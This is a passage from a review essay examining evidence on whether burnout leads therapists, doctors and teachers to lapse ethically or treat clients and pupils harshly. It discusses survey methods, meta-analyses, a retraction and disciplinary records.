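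Researchers also tend to find their respondents in professional directories, which leave out therapists who have lost their licence or stopped work through illness or addiction. When Hammond and colleagues recruited six burnt-out psychologists for interviews, they did not invite anyone the regulator had reprimanded, for ethical reasons. Studies of burnout may therefore miss the people whose burnout had the worst results, if burnout does lead to misconduct.

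Those who do answer may not be frank. Dickeson included a scale that measures the wish to look good. People who scored higher on it gave more respectable answers on the index of past thoughts and behaviour and, to a lesser extent, on the scale of ethical judgement, but not on the questionnaire about what they would probably do. The pattern of predictors was similar on all three, which suggests that the wish to look good did not produce that pattern. Candour can distort the results in the opposite direction if therapists who readily admit to unhappiness also readily admit to flirting with a client.

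A more serious problem is that surveys usually measure how therapists feel now but record whether they have *ever* had sexual contact with a client. The six psychologists whom Hammond and colleagues interviewed had been burnt out for between 3 and 12 months, and a career may last 30 years. If every offender in a survey had acted during a year of severe burnout and had since recovered, the survey would show no link between burnout and misconduct. Conversely, a positive link such as Jackson and Nuttall's may reflect guilt or fear of exposure after the act.

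Dickeson's approach has the advantage of avoiding this mismatch, because it asks therapists what they would do today. But people answer such questions with time to think. A therapist may sincerely reject a decision in a survey and still make it at the end of a bad week. Weakened self-control would produce this difference between answers and conduct.

Repeated surveys of the same therapists would be more informative. They are feasible, since Van Hoy's project included a one-year study of how psychotherapists' burnout and well-being changed during the pandemic. Adding a few questions about lapses common enough to count, such as forgotten appointments, impatience with clients and sessions that ran over, would show whether therapists lapse more after becoming exhausted and less once they recover.

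## Surveys of doctors on burnout and unprofessional behaviour

Researchers have measured burnout and conduct in the same people more often among doctors than in any other helping profession. In dozens of surveys, doctors have reported both how exhausted they are and whether they have made errors, cut corners or treated patients badly. This conduct is mostly careless treatment, false entries in records and poor communication, and rarely exploitation.

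### Dishonesty among medical students and doctors

The clearest single study is *Relationship Between Burnout and Professional Conduct and Attitudes Among US Medical Students* (2010), for which Dyrbye and colleagues surveyed all students at seven American medical schools in spring 2009. Of the 4,400 students, 2,682 replied. They completed the Maslach Burnout Inventory and answered questions about their own conduct. According to Medical Xpress' *Burnout associated with self-reported unprofessional conduct among medical students* (2010), the conduct questions covered cheating, such as using a crib sheet, and dishonesty with patients' records, such as reporting part of an examination as normal when the student had left it out.

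Of the students, 52.8 per cent were burnt out. Among these, 35.0 per cent admitted at least one unprofessional behaviour, compared with 21.9 per cent of the others. Fewer than 10 per cent of all the students admitted academic cheating, but up to 43 per cent admitted unprofessional conduct in patient care. The count of students who admitted at least one behaviour presumably left out the most common one, because otherwise the overall figure would have been at least 43 per cent.

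Researchers usually express such differences as an odds ratio, the odds of an outcome in one group divided by the odds in another. If 35 per cent of a group did something, the odds are 35 to 65. When an outcome is common, an odds ratio makes the difference look larger than the percentages do. Dyrbye and colleagues give an odds ratio of 1.89 for burnout, although burnt-out students were only 1.6 times as likely as the others to admit a lapse. The odds ratio fell to 1.76 after the researchers allowed for students' personal and professional characteristics.

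Burnout leaves much of the misconduct unexplained. Most burnt-out students admitted no lapse. Based on the percentages, about 474 burnt-out students and 265 others did admit one, so more than a third of the students who admitted a lapse were not burnt out.

The survey also asked about six situations involving relationships with industry. Only 362 of 2,531 students gave answers consistent with the American Medical Association's guidelines. Even if none of the 362 was burnt out, more than two-thirds of the students without burnout must have given answers that conflicted with the guidelines. Local custom or ignorance of the guidelines explains those answers better than exhaustion does.

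Practising doctors show a similar pattern. Dyrbye, West and colleagues (2019), in *Relationship Between Burnout, Professional Behaviors, and Cost-Conscious Attitudes Among US Physicians*, analysed answers from 801 doctors. Of these, 32.0 per cent had closed a patient's file by recording something they had not done, and 4.9 per cent had been dishonest in other ways, such as claiming unearned credit for training. Burnt-out doctors had twice the odds of admitting at least one unprofessional behaviour, after adjustment for personal and professional characteristics.

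False entries of this kind save time, so heavy paperwork could cause both the exhaustion and the dishonesty. A doctor with thirty files to close before she can go home has a reason to tick a box for advice she never gave, whether or not she is burnt out. Claiming unearned training credit also saves time, but far fewer doctors did it, perhaps because the need arises less often.

Other surveys of students find weaker links. *The prevalence and effect of burnout on graduate healthcare students*, a review, found four surveys of medical students that covered burnout and professionalism, with odds ratios from 1.15 to 1.89. The seven-school survey had the highest ratio, though it was also the largest of the four.

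### Interns in Riyadh

A much smaller survey shows how the choice of questions can create a link. Ali, Marwa and colleagues (2021), in *The prevalence of burnout among interns in Riyadh, Saudi Arabia*, sent a questionnaire to WhatsApp groups for medical interns, who have finished their studies but do not yet have a licence. They stopped at 270 replies. Half the interns scored high on burnout, and 16 of the 270 (5.9 per cent) scored high on a scale of unethical behaviour.

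The 5.9 per cent is the share of interns with a high average score over ten questions, but far more admitted individual lapses. Some 47 per cent had lied to a patient or a senior colleague at least once, though most of these said they did so rarely, and 25 per cent had been rude to a patient or a patient's family.

Unethical behaviour had no clear link with overall burnout, general exhaustion or exhaustion from work. Ten of the 16 interns with high scores for unethical behaviour were burnt out overall, compared with 125 of the other 254, a difference that chance could easily produce.

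Only burnout related to patients was linked to unethical behaviour. The questions about it included whether interns found patients frustrating or were tired of working with them. Of the 88 interns who scored high on this type of burnout, 12 (14 per cent) also scored high on unethical behaviour, compared with 4 of the other 182 (2 per cent). This fits the idea that callousness, rather than tiredness alone, leads to misconduct, but the numbers are very small.

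Ali and colleagues also took their ten questions on unethical behaviour from earlier articles and did not test them as a scale. One asks whether the intern has ever misjudged a situation "due to burnout and/or personal involvement", and another asks whether lack of sleep affects the quality of care they give. Both questions include the supposed cause in their wording, which makes it more striking that overall burnout did not predict the scores.

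### Two meta-analyses and a retraction

The best-known figures on doctors come from a meta-analysis that its journal later retracted. *Association between physician burnout and patient safety, professionalism and patient satisfaction* (Panagioti, Geraghty and colleagues, 2018) combined 47 studies of 42,473 doctors. According to Retraction Watch's *JAMA journal retracts well-publicized paper linking doctor burnout to patient safety* (2020), news coverage reported that burnt-out doctors were twice as likely to be involved in safety incidents and to give poor care because of low professionalism.

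After critics found errors, the University of Manchester investigated. Its panel found no evidence of deliberate fabrication but concluded that the review process was flawed, that the paper probably contained more errors, and that the results could not be confirmed. The journal's editors, Bauchner and Redberg, retracted the paper in *Notice of Retraction* (2020).

The retracted paper's ten authors and one new colleague then published a larger analysis. *Associations of physician burnout with career engagement and quality of patient care* (Hodkinson, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) combined 170 studies of 239,246 doctors, though most of the studies were about job satisfaction and plans to quit. This time the researchers asked every study's authors to check the data. About half replied, and the data were accurate for 96 per cent of those studies.

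The new odds ratios are almost the same as the old ones, which the medical news site Healio (2018) reported when the first paper came out.

| Outcome | Odds ratio, 2018 (retracted) | Odds ratio, 2022 | Studies and doctors, 2022 | Prediction interval, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low professionalism | 2.31 | 2.33 | 40 studies, 32,321 doctors | 0.88 to 6.16 |
| Patient safety incidents | 1.96 | 2.04 | 35 studies, 41,059 doctors | 0.71 to 5.81 |
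| Dissatisfied patients | 2.28 | 2.22 | 8 studies, 1,002 doctors | – |

The retraction therefore does not remove the link, but the second analysis is not an independent check of the first, because the same team ran both analyses, which must share many underlying studies.

An odds ratio of 2.33 means that burnt-out doctors are less than 2.33 times as likely as other doctors to lapse, because odds are not the same as probabilities. If 22 per cent of doctors without burnout lapsed, as in the survey of students, about 40 per cent of burnt-out doctors would, which is 1.8 times the share.

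The last column in the table shows how much the studies' results vary. It gives the prediction interval, the range in which the result of a new, similar study would probably fall. For low professionalism, the interval runs from 0.88, where burnt-out doctors behave slightly better than others, to 6.16, where they behave far worse. Hodkinson and colleagues warn that their results may overestimate the association, partly because the studies defined the outcomes so differently.

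### What counts as low professionalism

In the retracted paper, Panagioti and colleagues counted four kinds of conduct as low professionalism: failure to follow treatment guidelines, reduced integrity (they give malpractice claims as an example), poor communication and low empathy. The researchers who followed them used a similar category, also based on an established definition. A doctor who orders an unnecessary test therefore goes into the same category as one who lies to a patient.

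Low empathy is also almost the same as depersonalisation, so part of the link between burnout and low professionalism is circular. As one would expect, Hodkinson and colleagues found that depersonalisation was more strongly linked to low professionalism (an odds ratio of 2.93) than emotional exhaustion was (2.45).

The overlap cannot explain the whole link, because emotionally exhausted doctors also reported more lapses. Among the patient-care results for which the team calculated a prediction interval, the link between emotional exhaustion and safety incidents was the most consistent. Its odds ratio was 2.15, with a prediction interval of 1.19 to 3.86, so a new study would probably find a link in the same direction. If exhaustion causes any lapses, it should cause careless ones, and incidents such as prescribing errors are usually careless.

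### Lapses that other people record

About four-fifths of the studies of safety incidents and professionalism relied on doctors' reports of their own conduct. Differences in candour alone could therefore produce a link between burnout and these outcomes. Suppose that 30 per cent of doctors have falsified a record, whether or not they are burnt out. If 80 per cent of the burnt-out offenders admit it but only 50 per cent of the others do, a survey will record rates of 24 and 15 per cent. The odds ratio would be 1.79, about the same as the adjusted figure for the American students, even though burnout had no effect on conduct.

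Burnt-out doctors may also judge themselves more harshly, since a low opinion of one's own work is part of burnout. This probably distorts the findings on safety incidents less, because a sense of reduced accomplishment was less strongly linked to incidents than exhaustion or depersonalisation was.

The link is much weaker when the information comes from records rather than doctors' own reports. The retracted paper compared the two, and MDedge, another medical news site, gives the results. The odds ratios based on doctors' own reports were 2.07 for safety incidents and 2.67 for low professionalism. Those based on hospital records were 1.00 and 1.15, neither statistically significant. These figures are weak evidence by themselves because they come from a retracted paper and only four studies of incidents used such records. Hodkinson and colleagues could not repeat the comparison because too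 few studies used anything but self-reports.

Other reviews report similar results. *Effect of burnout among physicians on observed adverse patient outcomes* cites a review that found five studies of burnout and observed clinical outcomes, none of which showed a significant link. In 2025, *Healthcare workers' sustainable employability in relation to quality of care* brought together 11 reviews on burnout, nine of which covered errors and other safety events. Four associated burnout with more of these events. Two found a link only with errors that staff believed they had made, not with errors found by auditing patients' charts. Another review found the evidence inconclusive. Reviews of the same subject often include the same studies, so the number of reviews that reach a conclusion is only weak evidence for it.

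Kwah and colleagues (2016), in *The Effect of Burnout on Medical Errors and Professionalism*, followed first-year residents, who are doctors in specialist training, at Mount Sinai in New York and compared their burnout with records of their errors and professionalism. They counted prescriptions that could have harmed a patient as errors, and measured professionalism by how promptly residents completed their notes and looked at laboratory results.

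Burnt-out residents made fewer prescribing errors than the others (0.55 per 100 prescriptions, compared with 0.78). Both groups completed about 84 per cent of discharge summaries and 94 per cent of outpatient charts on time. Burnt-out residents took an average of 72 minutes to look at laboratory results, compared with 27 for the others. But only 32 of the 54 residents answered the second survey, and 24 of these were burnt out, which left eight for comparison. With so few residents, even the 45-minute difference was not significant, so the study could easily have missed a real effect.

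Records also miss some lapses, because they show only what someone wrote down. A chart with a false entry will look complete to an auditor, and a sarcastic remark rarely gets into a chart. Some of the gap between self-reports and records may therefore come from lapses that only the doctor knows about.

Patients can report some of these lapses, and their answers don't depend on how frank the doctor is. In the 2022 meta-analysis, burnout in doctors was linked to patient dissatisfaction, most strongly for depersonalisation, with an odds ratio of 3.82. The result for emotional exhaustion was too uncertain to show a link.

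*Integrating teamwork, clinician occupational well-being and patient safety* reports a similar finding from Halbesleben and Rathert's study of 178 pairs of doctors and patients. The more detached the doctor, the longer the patient reported taking to recover after leaving hospital. The doctor's exhaustion was not linked to recovery. Patients seem to notice when a doctor has stopped caring, but dissatisfaction and slow recovery are not in themselves signs of misconduct, and treating sicker patients may make doctors detached.

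### Exaggerated results

Tawfik, Scheid and colleagues (2019), in *Evidence Relating Health Care Provider Burnout and Quality of Care*, tested whether the literature was distorted because studies that link burnout to worse care are easier to publish. They reviewed 123 publications on 241,553 doctors, nurses and other staff. Of 114 pairings of a burnout measure with a care measure, 58 linked burnout to worse care, 50 showed no significant effect and 6 linked it to better care.

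Tawfik and colleagues then compared the number of significant results with the number expected. Even if burnout does worsen care, some studies should miss the effect because they have too few participants. The team calculated that 62 per cent of the studies should have found a significant result, but 73 per cent did. Researchers may have left non-significant results unpublished, or tried several analyses and reported only a significant one. The excess was greatest for the least rigorous measures of care.

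An excess of 11 percentage points suggests that the true odds ratios are lower than the published ones, but not that the whole link is false. The test cannot show which results are exaggerated or by how much. Physician's Weekly (2019) quotes the team's view that the effect may be particularly small for objective measures of quality, which agrees with the findings from hospital records. The 2022 meta-analysis also found signs of publication bias for both low professionalism and safety incidents.

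### Workload, depression and alcohol

Working conditions could explain part of whatever link remains. Hodkinson and colleagues found a stronger link between burnout and low professionalism among residents and hospital doctors, and a weaker one among doctors over 50. Young hospital doctors may be more sensitive to burnout, or they may have heavier workloads. Hodkinson and colleagues also suggest that the link between burnout and safety incidents may be due more to the organisation or work setting than to the doctor's burnout. Only 59 per cent of the studies they reviewed adjusted adequately for other possible causes.

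Depression is another possible cause, and it overlaps with burnout. In the retracted meta-analysis, depression or emotional distress had a somewhat stronger link with safety incidents than burnout did, and a weaker link with low professionalism. Kwah and colleagues cite a study that measured paediatric residents' errors objectively. Depressed residents made more errors than their colleagues, but burnt-out residents did not. Depression may therefore cause some of the errors that researchers attribute to burnout.

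For dishonesty, however, the evidence points to burnout rather than depression. The survey of American medical students measured burnout, depression and quality of life. When Dyrbye and colleagues analysed all three together, only burnout was independently linked to unprofessional behaviour. One explanation is that burnout includes cynicism about the work, and people who no longer believe in their work may see less reason to do it honestly. Depressed doctors can be slow and forgetful but still care a great deal about their patients.

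Alcohol could also make the findings harder to interpret. Panagioti and colleagues note that burnout is associated with problematic drinking. If exhausted doctors drink to cope and then make mistakes, burnout is the original cause, but if the drinking came first, it may have caused both the exhaustion and the mistakes. The 2022 meta-analysis tested whether age, sex, specialty, experience and several other factors changed the strength of the link, but not whether drinking did. Its results therefore don't distinguish exhausted doctors who are sober from those who drink heavily, though the two groups need different kinds of help.

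### Whether burnout or the lapse comes first

Most of these surveys questioned doctors only once. Of the 170 studies in the 2022 meta-analysis, 20 followed doctors over time, and those 20 covered only 3 per cent of the doctors.

One study that followed doctors over time supports the view that burnout comes before errors. *Integrating teamwork, clinician occupational well-being and patient safety* describes how Hayashino and colleagues measured burnout in 836 Japanese doctors and later asked them about errors. Doctors with high emotional exhaustion at the start went on to report 2.3 times as many errors, and those with high depersonalisation 2.7 times as many. But earlier errors could have caused the burnout, and doctors who were already making many errors would probably have continued to do so. The doctors also reported their own errors, so differences in candour could have affected the results.

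Errors can distress the doctors who make them. Hodkinson and colleagues write that harm to a patient, or the realisation that they have given poor care, can lead doctors to burn out and even quit. Malpractice claims, which the retracted paper counted as a sign of low professionalism, may likewise cause burnout rather than result from it.

Trouble with boundaries may also exhaust doctors. Lampe, Hitching and colleagues (2023), in *Being a 'good' doctor*, reviewed research and published cases on non-sexual boundaries, such as gifts, favours, personal disclosures and contact on social media. A colleague may ask for a prescription in the corridor, or a rural doctor may have to treat her friends. Codes of conduct offer little guidance on such requests and few doctors have been trained to refuse them, so each one is stressful. The review found little research on how common these problems are and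 did not measure how much burnout they cause.

If boundary problems are a source of burnout, time off would help only until the next request. Training doctors to say no might reduce both the burnout and the lapses, but a survey taken afterwards could wrongly suggest that less burnout had led to better conduct. Tawfik and colleagues consider the direction of causation unknown. Experiments that change how tired doctors are, such as trials of shorter hours, can test it more directly than any survey.

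## Teachers' exhaustion and how they treat pupils

Teachers do most of their work in front of twenty or thirty pupils, who can tell researchers whether a teacher is friendly, well prepared or cruel. Studies of teachers can therefore avoid relying on self-reports, a weakness of most surveys of therapists and doctors. Several studies of teachers' coldness have used pupils' answers, but those that link stress to hitting and humiliation rely mainly on teachers' own accounts.

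### Coldness and neglect in the classroom

In *Does instructional quality mediate the link between teachers' emotional exhaustion*, Klusmann, Aldrup and colleagues (2022) analysed reports from teachers and ninth-graders at 840 secondary schools. They had data on about 17,000 pupils and 1,000 teachers in each of two subjects, German and English. In both subjects, more exhausted teachers gave less emotional support and organised their lessons less well. In German, their pupils also achieved less, and had less interest in the subject and less confidence in their ability.

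In a smaller study, *Teachers' feelings of burnout*, Wartenberg, Donker and colleagues (2025) measured all three parts of burnout in 80 secondary school teachers, and had 1,748 pupils as well as outside observers rate the teachers' conduct. Pupils rated teachers who were emotionally exhausted or had a low sense of accomplishment as less friendly. Pupils with less friendly teachers also felt worse in class. The links with exhaustion and low accomplishment are not circular, whereas a link with depersonalisation would partly be, because depersonalisation includes coldness towards pupils.

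Pupils' ratings depend on the pupil as well as the teacher. Oberle, Gist and colleagues (2020) had 676 pupils in 35 classes rate their teacher's social and emotional competence. Only 34 per cent of the variation in ratings was between classes, and the rest was between pupils rating the same teacher. Averaging each class's ratings removes much of this disagreement, but it does not help if the whole class is hostile, since a hostile class may both exhaust its teacher and rate her as unfriendly.

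Not every study finds a link. *Crossover of burnout in the classroom*, by Tikkanen, Pyhältö and colleagues, studied 104 Finnish teachers and 1,550 of their pupils and found that teachers' exhaustion was unrelated to how much support the pupils felt they got. But a study with 104 teachers would miss a true correlation of 0.15 about two times in three.

Madigan and Kim (2021), in *Does Teacher Burnout Affect Students?*, reviewed 14 studies with 5,311 teachers and 50,616 pupils. They included only studies that used test results or pupils' own reports, so the outcomes did not depend on teachers' candour. Among these, Arens and Morin found that pupils of exhausted teachers felt less supported, and Shen and colleagues found that pupils felt exhausted teachers did less to support their independence. Burnout was associated with lower achievement in four of the seven studies that measured achievement,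 with small to medium effects.

Pupils' lower achievement is weak evidence that their teacher neglects them. Maslach and Leiter, whom Madigan and Kim cite, proposed that burnt-out teachers put less effort into planning lessons, and a teacher who stops preparing altogether does fail her pupils. But a conscientious teacher may also teach badly when she is tired, or have a class that would have done poorly with any teacher.

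Ratings of the general atmosphere in a classroom suggest that exhausted teachers tend to withdraw a little from their pupils, as the account of burnout as withdrawal predicts. Lower scores for friendliness or support are not by themselves evidence of an ethical lapse, since a teacher who smiles less has not breached a duty. Neglect would mean, for example, ignoring a pupil who asks for help or no longer noticing when a child comes to school hungry, and these ratings do not record such failures.

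None of the 14 studies measured harsh treatment. Madigan and Kim found little evidence that teachers' burnout was related to pupils' depression or emotional distress. One would expect pupils to be unhappier if burnt-out teachers often humiliated them, so this finding is evidence against a link between burnout and harshness. The evidence is slight, because most pupils' happiness depends far more on their families and friends than on any one teacher.

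### Shouting, humiliation and hitting

Some of the most detailed research on stress and harsh treatment comes from East Africa, where many teachers routinely beat pupils. Researchers there study "violent discipline", the use of physical or psychological force to correct a child by causing pain or discomfort. It includes insults and humiliation as well as hitting.

Masath, Hinze and colleagues (2021), in *Factors Contributing to Violent Discipline in the Classroom*, surveyed teachers at 12 Tanzanian primary schools, most of them chosen at random. Of the 178 teachers they invited, 173 took part. The average class had 88 pupils, and the largest had 203. An interviewer guided each teacher through a list of 18 violent acts, 13 physical and 5 emotional, and the teacher reported how often they had done each one to pupils in the past month.

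The Tanzanian survey measured stress with the Copenhagen Burnout Inventory, a questionnaire about fatigue and exhaustion. One of its three parts covers exhaustion from working with clients, who in this case are pupils. Among the interns in Riyadh, similar questions about patients were the only burnout questions that predicted unethical behaviour. Part of the teachers' reported stress may therefore be weariness with pupils in particular.

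Teachers who were more stressed reported more violence. Two other surveys by overlapping teams found the same in secondary schools: Hecker, Goessman and colleagues (2018), in *Teachers’ stress intensifies violent disciplining in Tanzanian secondary schools*, and Ssenyonga, Hermenau and colleagues (2019), in *Stress and positive attitudes towards violent discipline are associated with school violence*.

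| Teachers surveyed | Year of survey | Number | Link between stress and violence (β) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tanzanian secondary school teachers | 2015 | 222 | 0.37 for physical, 0.18 for emotional |
| Ugandan secondary school teachers | 2017 | 291 | 0.20 |
| Tanzanian primary school teachers | 2019 | 173 | 0.23 |

The last column gives standardised coefficients (β), which put all measures on the same scale. A β of 0 means no link, and in simple cases β is the same as a correlation. Suppose a primary school teacher is more stressed than five in six of her colleagues but average on the other measures. If β is 0.23 and scores follow a bell curve, she would probably be more violent than about 59 per cent of her colleagues, a modest increase from the 50 per cent expected if there were no link.

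In the Ugandan survey, 86.5 per cent of the teachers said they had used violent discipline in the past month. Of the 702 pupils who answered, 91.5 per cent said they had experienced violence from teachers. The teachers therefore seem to have been fairly frank, perhaps because few were ashamed of the violence.

Almost all the teachers in the Ugandan survey used violence, so stress cannot determine whether a teacher does so. Even if every non-violent teacher had been in the less stressed half, 73 per cent of that half would still have used violence. Stress may make teachers hit or insult pupils more often, but most would do so even if they were less stressed.

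The stressed Tanzanian teachers also seem to have kept within limits. Masath and colleagues dropped four acts from their analysis because at most one teacher admitted to each. These were choking a pupil, deliberately burning or scalding one, threatening one with a weapon such as a knife, and throwing or knocking one down. Teachers may well have hidden such acts from an interviewer. But if exhaustion simply destroyed self-control, a few more of them would probably have gone beyond what their colleagues accept.

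### Stress compared with approval of violence

Masath and colleagues also asked teachers whether they thought each act was acceptable, and how much violence they had suffered from their own families as children. Approval had a much stronger link with violence (β of 0.41) than stress did (0.23), while the link with childhood experience was about as strong as the link with stress (0.21). If the three factors were unrelated to one another, squaring these figures would give the rough share of the variation in violence that each explains, which is about 17 per cent for approval, 5 per cent for stress and 4 per cent for childhood experience.

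The survey probably exaggerates the importance of approval. Teachers reported how often they committed certain acts and were then asked to judge those same acts, and people like to be consistent. Some may also approve of hitting because they already do it and do not want to think of themselves as cruel. The figure for stress is less open to these objections because the questions about exhaustion did not mention violence.

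Stress may also lead to violence partly by making teachers more approving of it. In the Ugandan survey, stressed teachers approved of violence more, and those who approved of it used it more, but this accounted for only a small part of the link between stress and violence (an indirect effect of 0.06). Masath and colleagues cite research in which teachers described violent discipline as cheap, easy and quick compared with the alternatives, which would give a tired teacher with 88 pupils a reason to prefer it.

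Tanzanian law allows corporal punishment within limits, and in the Ugandan survey 88 per cent of the teachers held favourable attitudes to violent discipline. For many of these teachers, a beating is an accepted method that they use more often under pressure, rather than a loss of self-control in which they do something they would normally condemn. Where schools and teachers reject hitting, exhaustion might instead lead to more shouting and sarcasm, for example. The size of the East African link is therefore a poor guide to the effects of stress elsewhere.

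Childhood experience of violence and approval of it are both fairly lasting, which supports the view that harsh conduct comes partly from the person rather than from a passing state. Teachers who had suffered more violence as children approved of it more (β of 0.39), which may be how some of them came to use it. In The Conversation's *Teachers use violence against children in Uganda*, researchers cite studies from other regions in which people who are violent in one setting are likely to be violent in others, and suggest programmes for staff who use violence against people other than pupils. A lighter timetable is unlikely to be enough for a teacher who is also violent at home.

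These findings suggest trying to change teachers' beliefs about discipline as well as reducing their stress. Ssenyonga, Hermenau and colleagues (2022), in *Reducing teachers' use of violence toward students*, tested a programme with both aims in a randomised trial in Ugandan secondary schools. Because the programme combined the two, we cannot tell from the trial which matters more.

### Sexual misconduct

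The East African surveys covered hitting and insults but not sexual contact with pupils. Their results on stress should not be extended to sexual abuse, because it often begins with weeks of special attention, favours and private messages rather than a moment of anger.

As with therapists, exhaustion is unlikely to be a direct cause of teachers' sexual misconduct with pupils. Exhausted teachers seem less friendly to their pupils, while a teacher who is drawing a pupil into a sexual relationship is usually friendlier to that pupil than to the rest of the class. Loneliness or a personal crisis is a more plausible cause, as it is for therapists who use clients to meet their own needs. For example, a recently divorced teacher might begin to rely on the admiration of a 17-year-old. This would not explain misconduct by a teacher with a lasting sexual interest in young children, who is a danger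 to them regardless of personal circumstances.

General surveys of teachers can hardly test whether divorce or bereavement makes a teacher more likely to abuse pupils. Only three of the teachers studied by Masath and colleagues were separated or divorced, and five were widowed. Suppose a survey of 1,000 teachers had the same proportions, and 10 of them had abused a pupil and admitted it. If divorce and bereavement had no effect, probably none or one of the 10 would be divorced, separated or widowed. If these losses tripled the risk, the number would probably still be only one or two. In reality, most offenders would deny the abuse, particularly with an interviewer beside them.

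Disciplinary files and interviews with offenders contain far more cases, but they are weak evidence that teachers' troubles cause abuse. As with therapists' life crises, we would need to know how many teachers in similar trouble did not abuse pupils, and whether the trouble began before the abuse.

### Pupils who abuse their teachers

So far this section has considered teachers' exhaustion as a possible cause of how they treat pupils. But pupils also insult, threaten and sometimes hit their teachers, which could itself be exhausting.

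Masluk, Gascón-Santos and colleagues (2022), in *The role of aggression and maladjustment in the teacher-student relationship on burnout*, surveyed 677 secondary school teachers in Aragón, Spain. Of these, 34.9 per cent had suffered verbal abuse from pupils or their families, and 3.8 per cent had been physically attacked. Insults correlated with emotional exhaustion (0.35) and with cynicism (0.21), the questionnaire's counterpart to depersonalisation. Threats correlated less strongly with the two measures (0.29 and 0.15).

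Physical attacks had almost no correlation with exhaustion (0.04), but they may still be very distressing for the teachers who experience them. Only about 26 of the 677 teachers had been attacked, and such a rare event cannot account for much of the variation in exhaustion across a whole profession. The attacks were also mild.

The survey measured everything at once, and Masluk and colleagues accept that the cause could run either way. Tired and cynical teachers might provoke mistrust, rejection or even violence in their pupils. Some of the paper's statistics are inconsistent. For example, the estimated effect of workload on exhaustion lies outside its own confidence interval, and the paper treats a correlation of 0.19 as non-significant, which would be very surprising with 677 teachers.

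*The association between pupils´ aggressive behaviour and burnout among Danish school teachers* (Winding, Aust and Andersen, 2022) is a better test of whether pupils' aggression leads to burnout or the reverse, because it surveyed the same 1,198 teachers in 2018 and again in 2019. The researchers compared roughly the quarter of teachers who had suffered the most harassment, threats or violence with the rest. For each type of aggression, the odds of burnout a year later were 1.6 times as high in the most exposed group, after adjustment for age, gender, experience and burnout at the start.

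About 21 per cent of the Danish teachers were burnt out at the second survey. If the odds ratio of 1.6 applied to the whole sample, the rate would be about 27 per cent among the quarter most exposed to abuse by pupils and 19 per cent among the others. Abuse would then be a partial cause of burnout, since most of the burnt-out teachers would still come from the less exposed group.

Adjusting for earlier burnout makes it less likely that the link arose only because burnt-out teachers provoke their pupils. But the teachers themselves reported the aggression, and a teacher who is becoming exhausted may remember more insults, or see a threat in what a rested colleague would laugh off. Only 47 per cent of the teachers approached answered the first survey, and about half of those did not take part in the second. If the worst affected had gone on sick leave or left teaching, the study would underestimate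 the harm.

Badger, Maile and colleagues (2026), in *School Disruption and Classroom Climate on Teachers’ Burnout and Wellbeing*, asked children at more than 120 British primary schools whether they had bullied others, so that the measure did not rely on teachers' perceptions. In classes with more bullies, teachers felt less effective, but they were not significantly more exhausted or cynical. This may mean that exhaustion affects how teachers see their classes, as well as the reverse. But bullying another child is different from abusing a teacher, and the estimate for exhaustion was too imprecise to rule out a moderate effect.

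The influence could also run in both directions. Badger and colleagues describe a possible downward spiral in which burnt-out teachers manage their classes less well, pupils misbehave more, and the teachers feel even less effective. Researchers who survey teachers after this has begun may be unable to tell which came first.

### If difficult classes cause both exhaustion and harshness

Difficult classes could exhaust teachers and separately provoke them to shout, as heavy workloads do with doctors. A rough calculation indicates how much of the link between exhaustion and harshness this might explain. If exhaustion has no effect of its own, its correlation with harshness equals the correlation of class difficulty with exhaustion multiplied by that of class difficulty with harshness. In Aragón, insults from pupils correlated at 0.35 with exhaustion. With that figure, class difficulty would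 need a correlation of 0.66 with harshness to produce the whole link of 0.23 found in Tanzanian primary schools, well above the 0.41 for approval of violence. A correlation of 0.3 would produce a link of about 0.1, a little under half of the total.

This calculation combines figures from two very different school systems, and insults are only one sign of a difficult class. A better measure of difficulty might be more closely related to exhaustion and so explain more of the link between exhaustion and harshness. On these figures, difficult classes could plausibly account for a large part of that link but probably not all of it.

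Difficult classes may instead exhaust teachers, and that exhaustion may lead them to treat pupils harshly. Hecker and colleagues found that teachers who felt under pressure or had difficulties in class used more violence, and that stress statistically accounted for at least part of this link. Ssenyonga and Hecker, in *Job Perceptions Contribute to Stress among Secondary School Teachers in Southwestern Uganda*, also found that teaching difficulties and pressure at work contributed to stress. But the data would look much the same if teachers' violence made pupils unruly and the unruly pupils then exhausted the teachers.

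The right response for schools depends on how a difficult class leads a teacher to treat pupils harshly. If the class causes exhaustion and harshness separately, a teacher who takes two weeks off will come back rested to the same pupils and start shouting again. Smaller classes or a second adult in the room would reduce both problems. If the class makes her harsh by exhausting her, rest would also help, but only until the class had worn her out again.

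Teachers' exhaustion may harm pupils mainly when the class is difficult. In a study by Hoglund and colleagues, which Madigan and Kim reviewed, teachers' burnout on its own was not associated with how engaged pupils were, but it predicted a decline in engagement over time when combined with high levels of aggression, hyperactivity and attention problems among the pupils. The same may be true of harshness, since an exhausted teacher with a quiet class has little reason to lose her temper. If so, schools would do best not to give their most difficult classes to teachers who are already worn out.

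Adjusting for pupils' behaviour in a survey would not settle the question, because if harsh teachers make their classes more difficult, the adjustment would remove part of the effect that researchers want to measure. Observing the same teacher with several classes would be more informative. Most secondary school teachers have several, so researchers can see how an exhausted teacher treats different groups of pupils. A teacher who is harsh with every class during an exhausting term is probably harsh because of her own condition, while one who is harsh only with a single unruly class is probably reacting to it. Another test, which Madigan and Kim suggest, is to assign pupils to classes at random, so that exhausted teachers do not start the year with more than their share of difficult pupils.

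## What disciplinary and treatment records say about the condition of offenders

General surveys reach few serious offenders and depend on them to admit what they did. Regulators and clinics see professionals whose misconduct has already come to light, and often learn a good deal about what was happening in their lives at the time. In British disciplinary files, most men who committed sexual misconduct wanted sex and abused their position to get it. American psychoanalysts who treat offenders more often describe an unhappy therapist who fell in love with one patient during a personal crisis.

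### 6,714 British disciplinary decisions

In *Bad apples?*, Searle, Rice and colleagues (2017) analysed the written decisions from 6,714 "fitness to practise" hearings, at which a panel decides whether a professional may go on working. Only the most serious complaints reach a hearing. The cases involved 4,852 nurses and midwives, 633 doctors and 1,229 allied professionals, such as paramedics, social workers and physiotherapists. Together they faced 17,301 charges, from poor record keeping to manslaughter.

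The researchers first looked at which charges tended to occur together. For each pair of charges, they divided the number of files with both by the number with at least one. Suppose 100 files include a charge of ill health, 80 include alcohol abuse, and 60 include both. Then 120 files have at least one, and the score is 60 divided by 120, or 0.5. The researchers left out files with neither charge, because otherwise any two rare charges would look related just because most files had neither.

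They then read samples of the decisions closely and noted who the target was, where the misconduct took place, and what triggered it, such as sexual motivation or pressure at home or work. They recorded only what a decision stated.

Searle and colleagues describe three kinds of offender. Self-serving offenders plan their misconduct and often have several victims. Offenders corrupted by their workplace learn from colleagues that misconduct is normal. Depleted offenders used to behave well, but stress has worn them down until they make mistakes and leave things undone.

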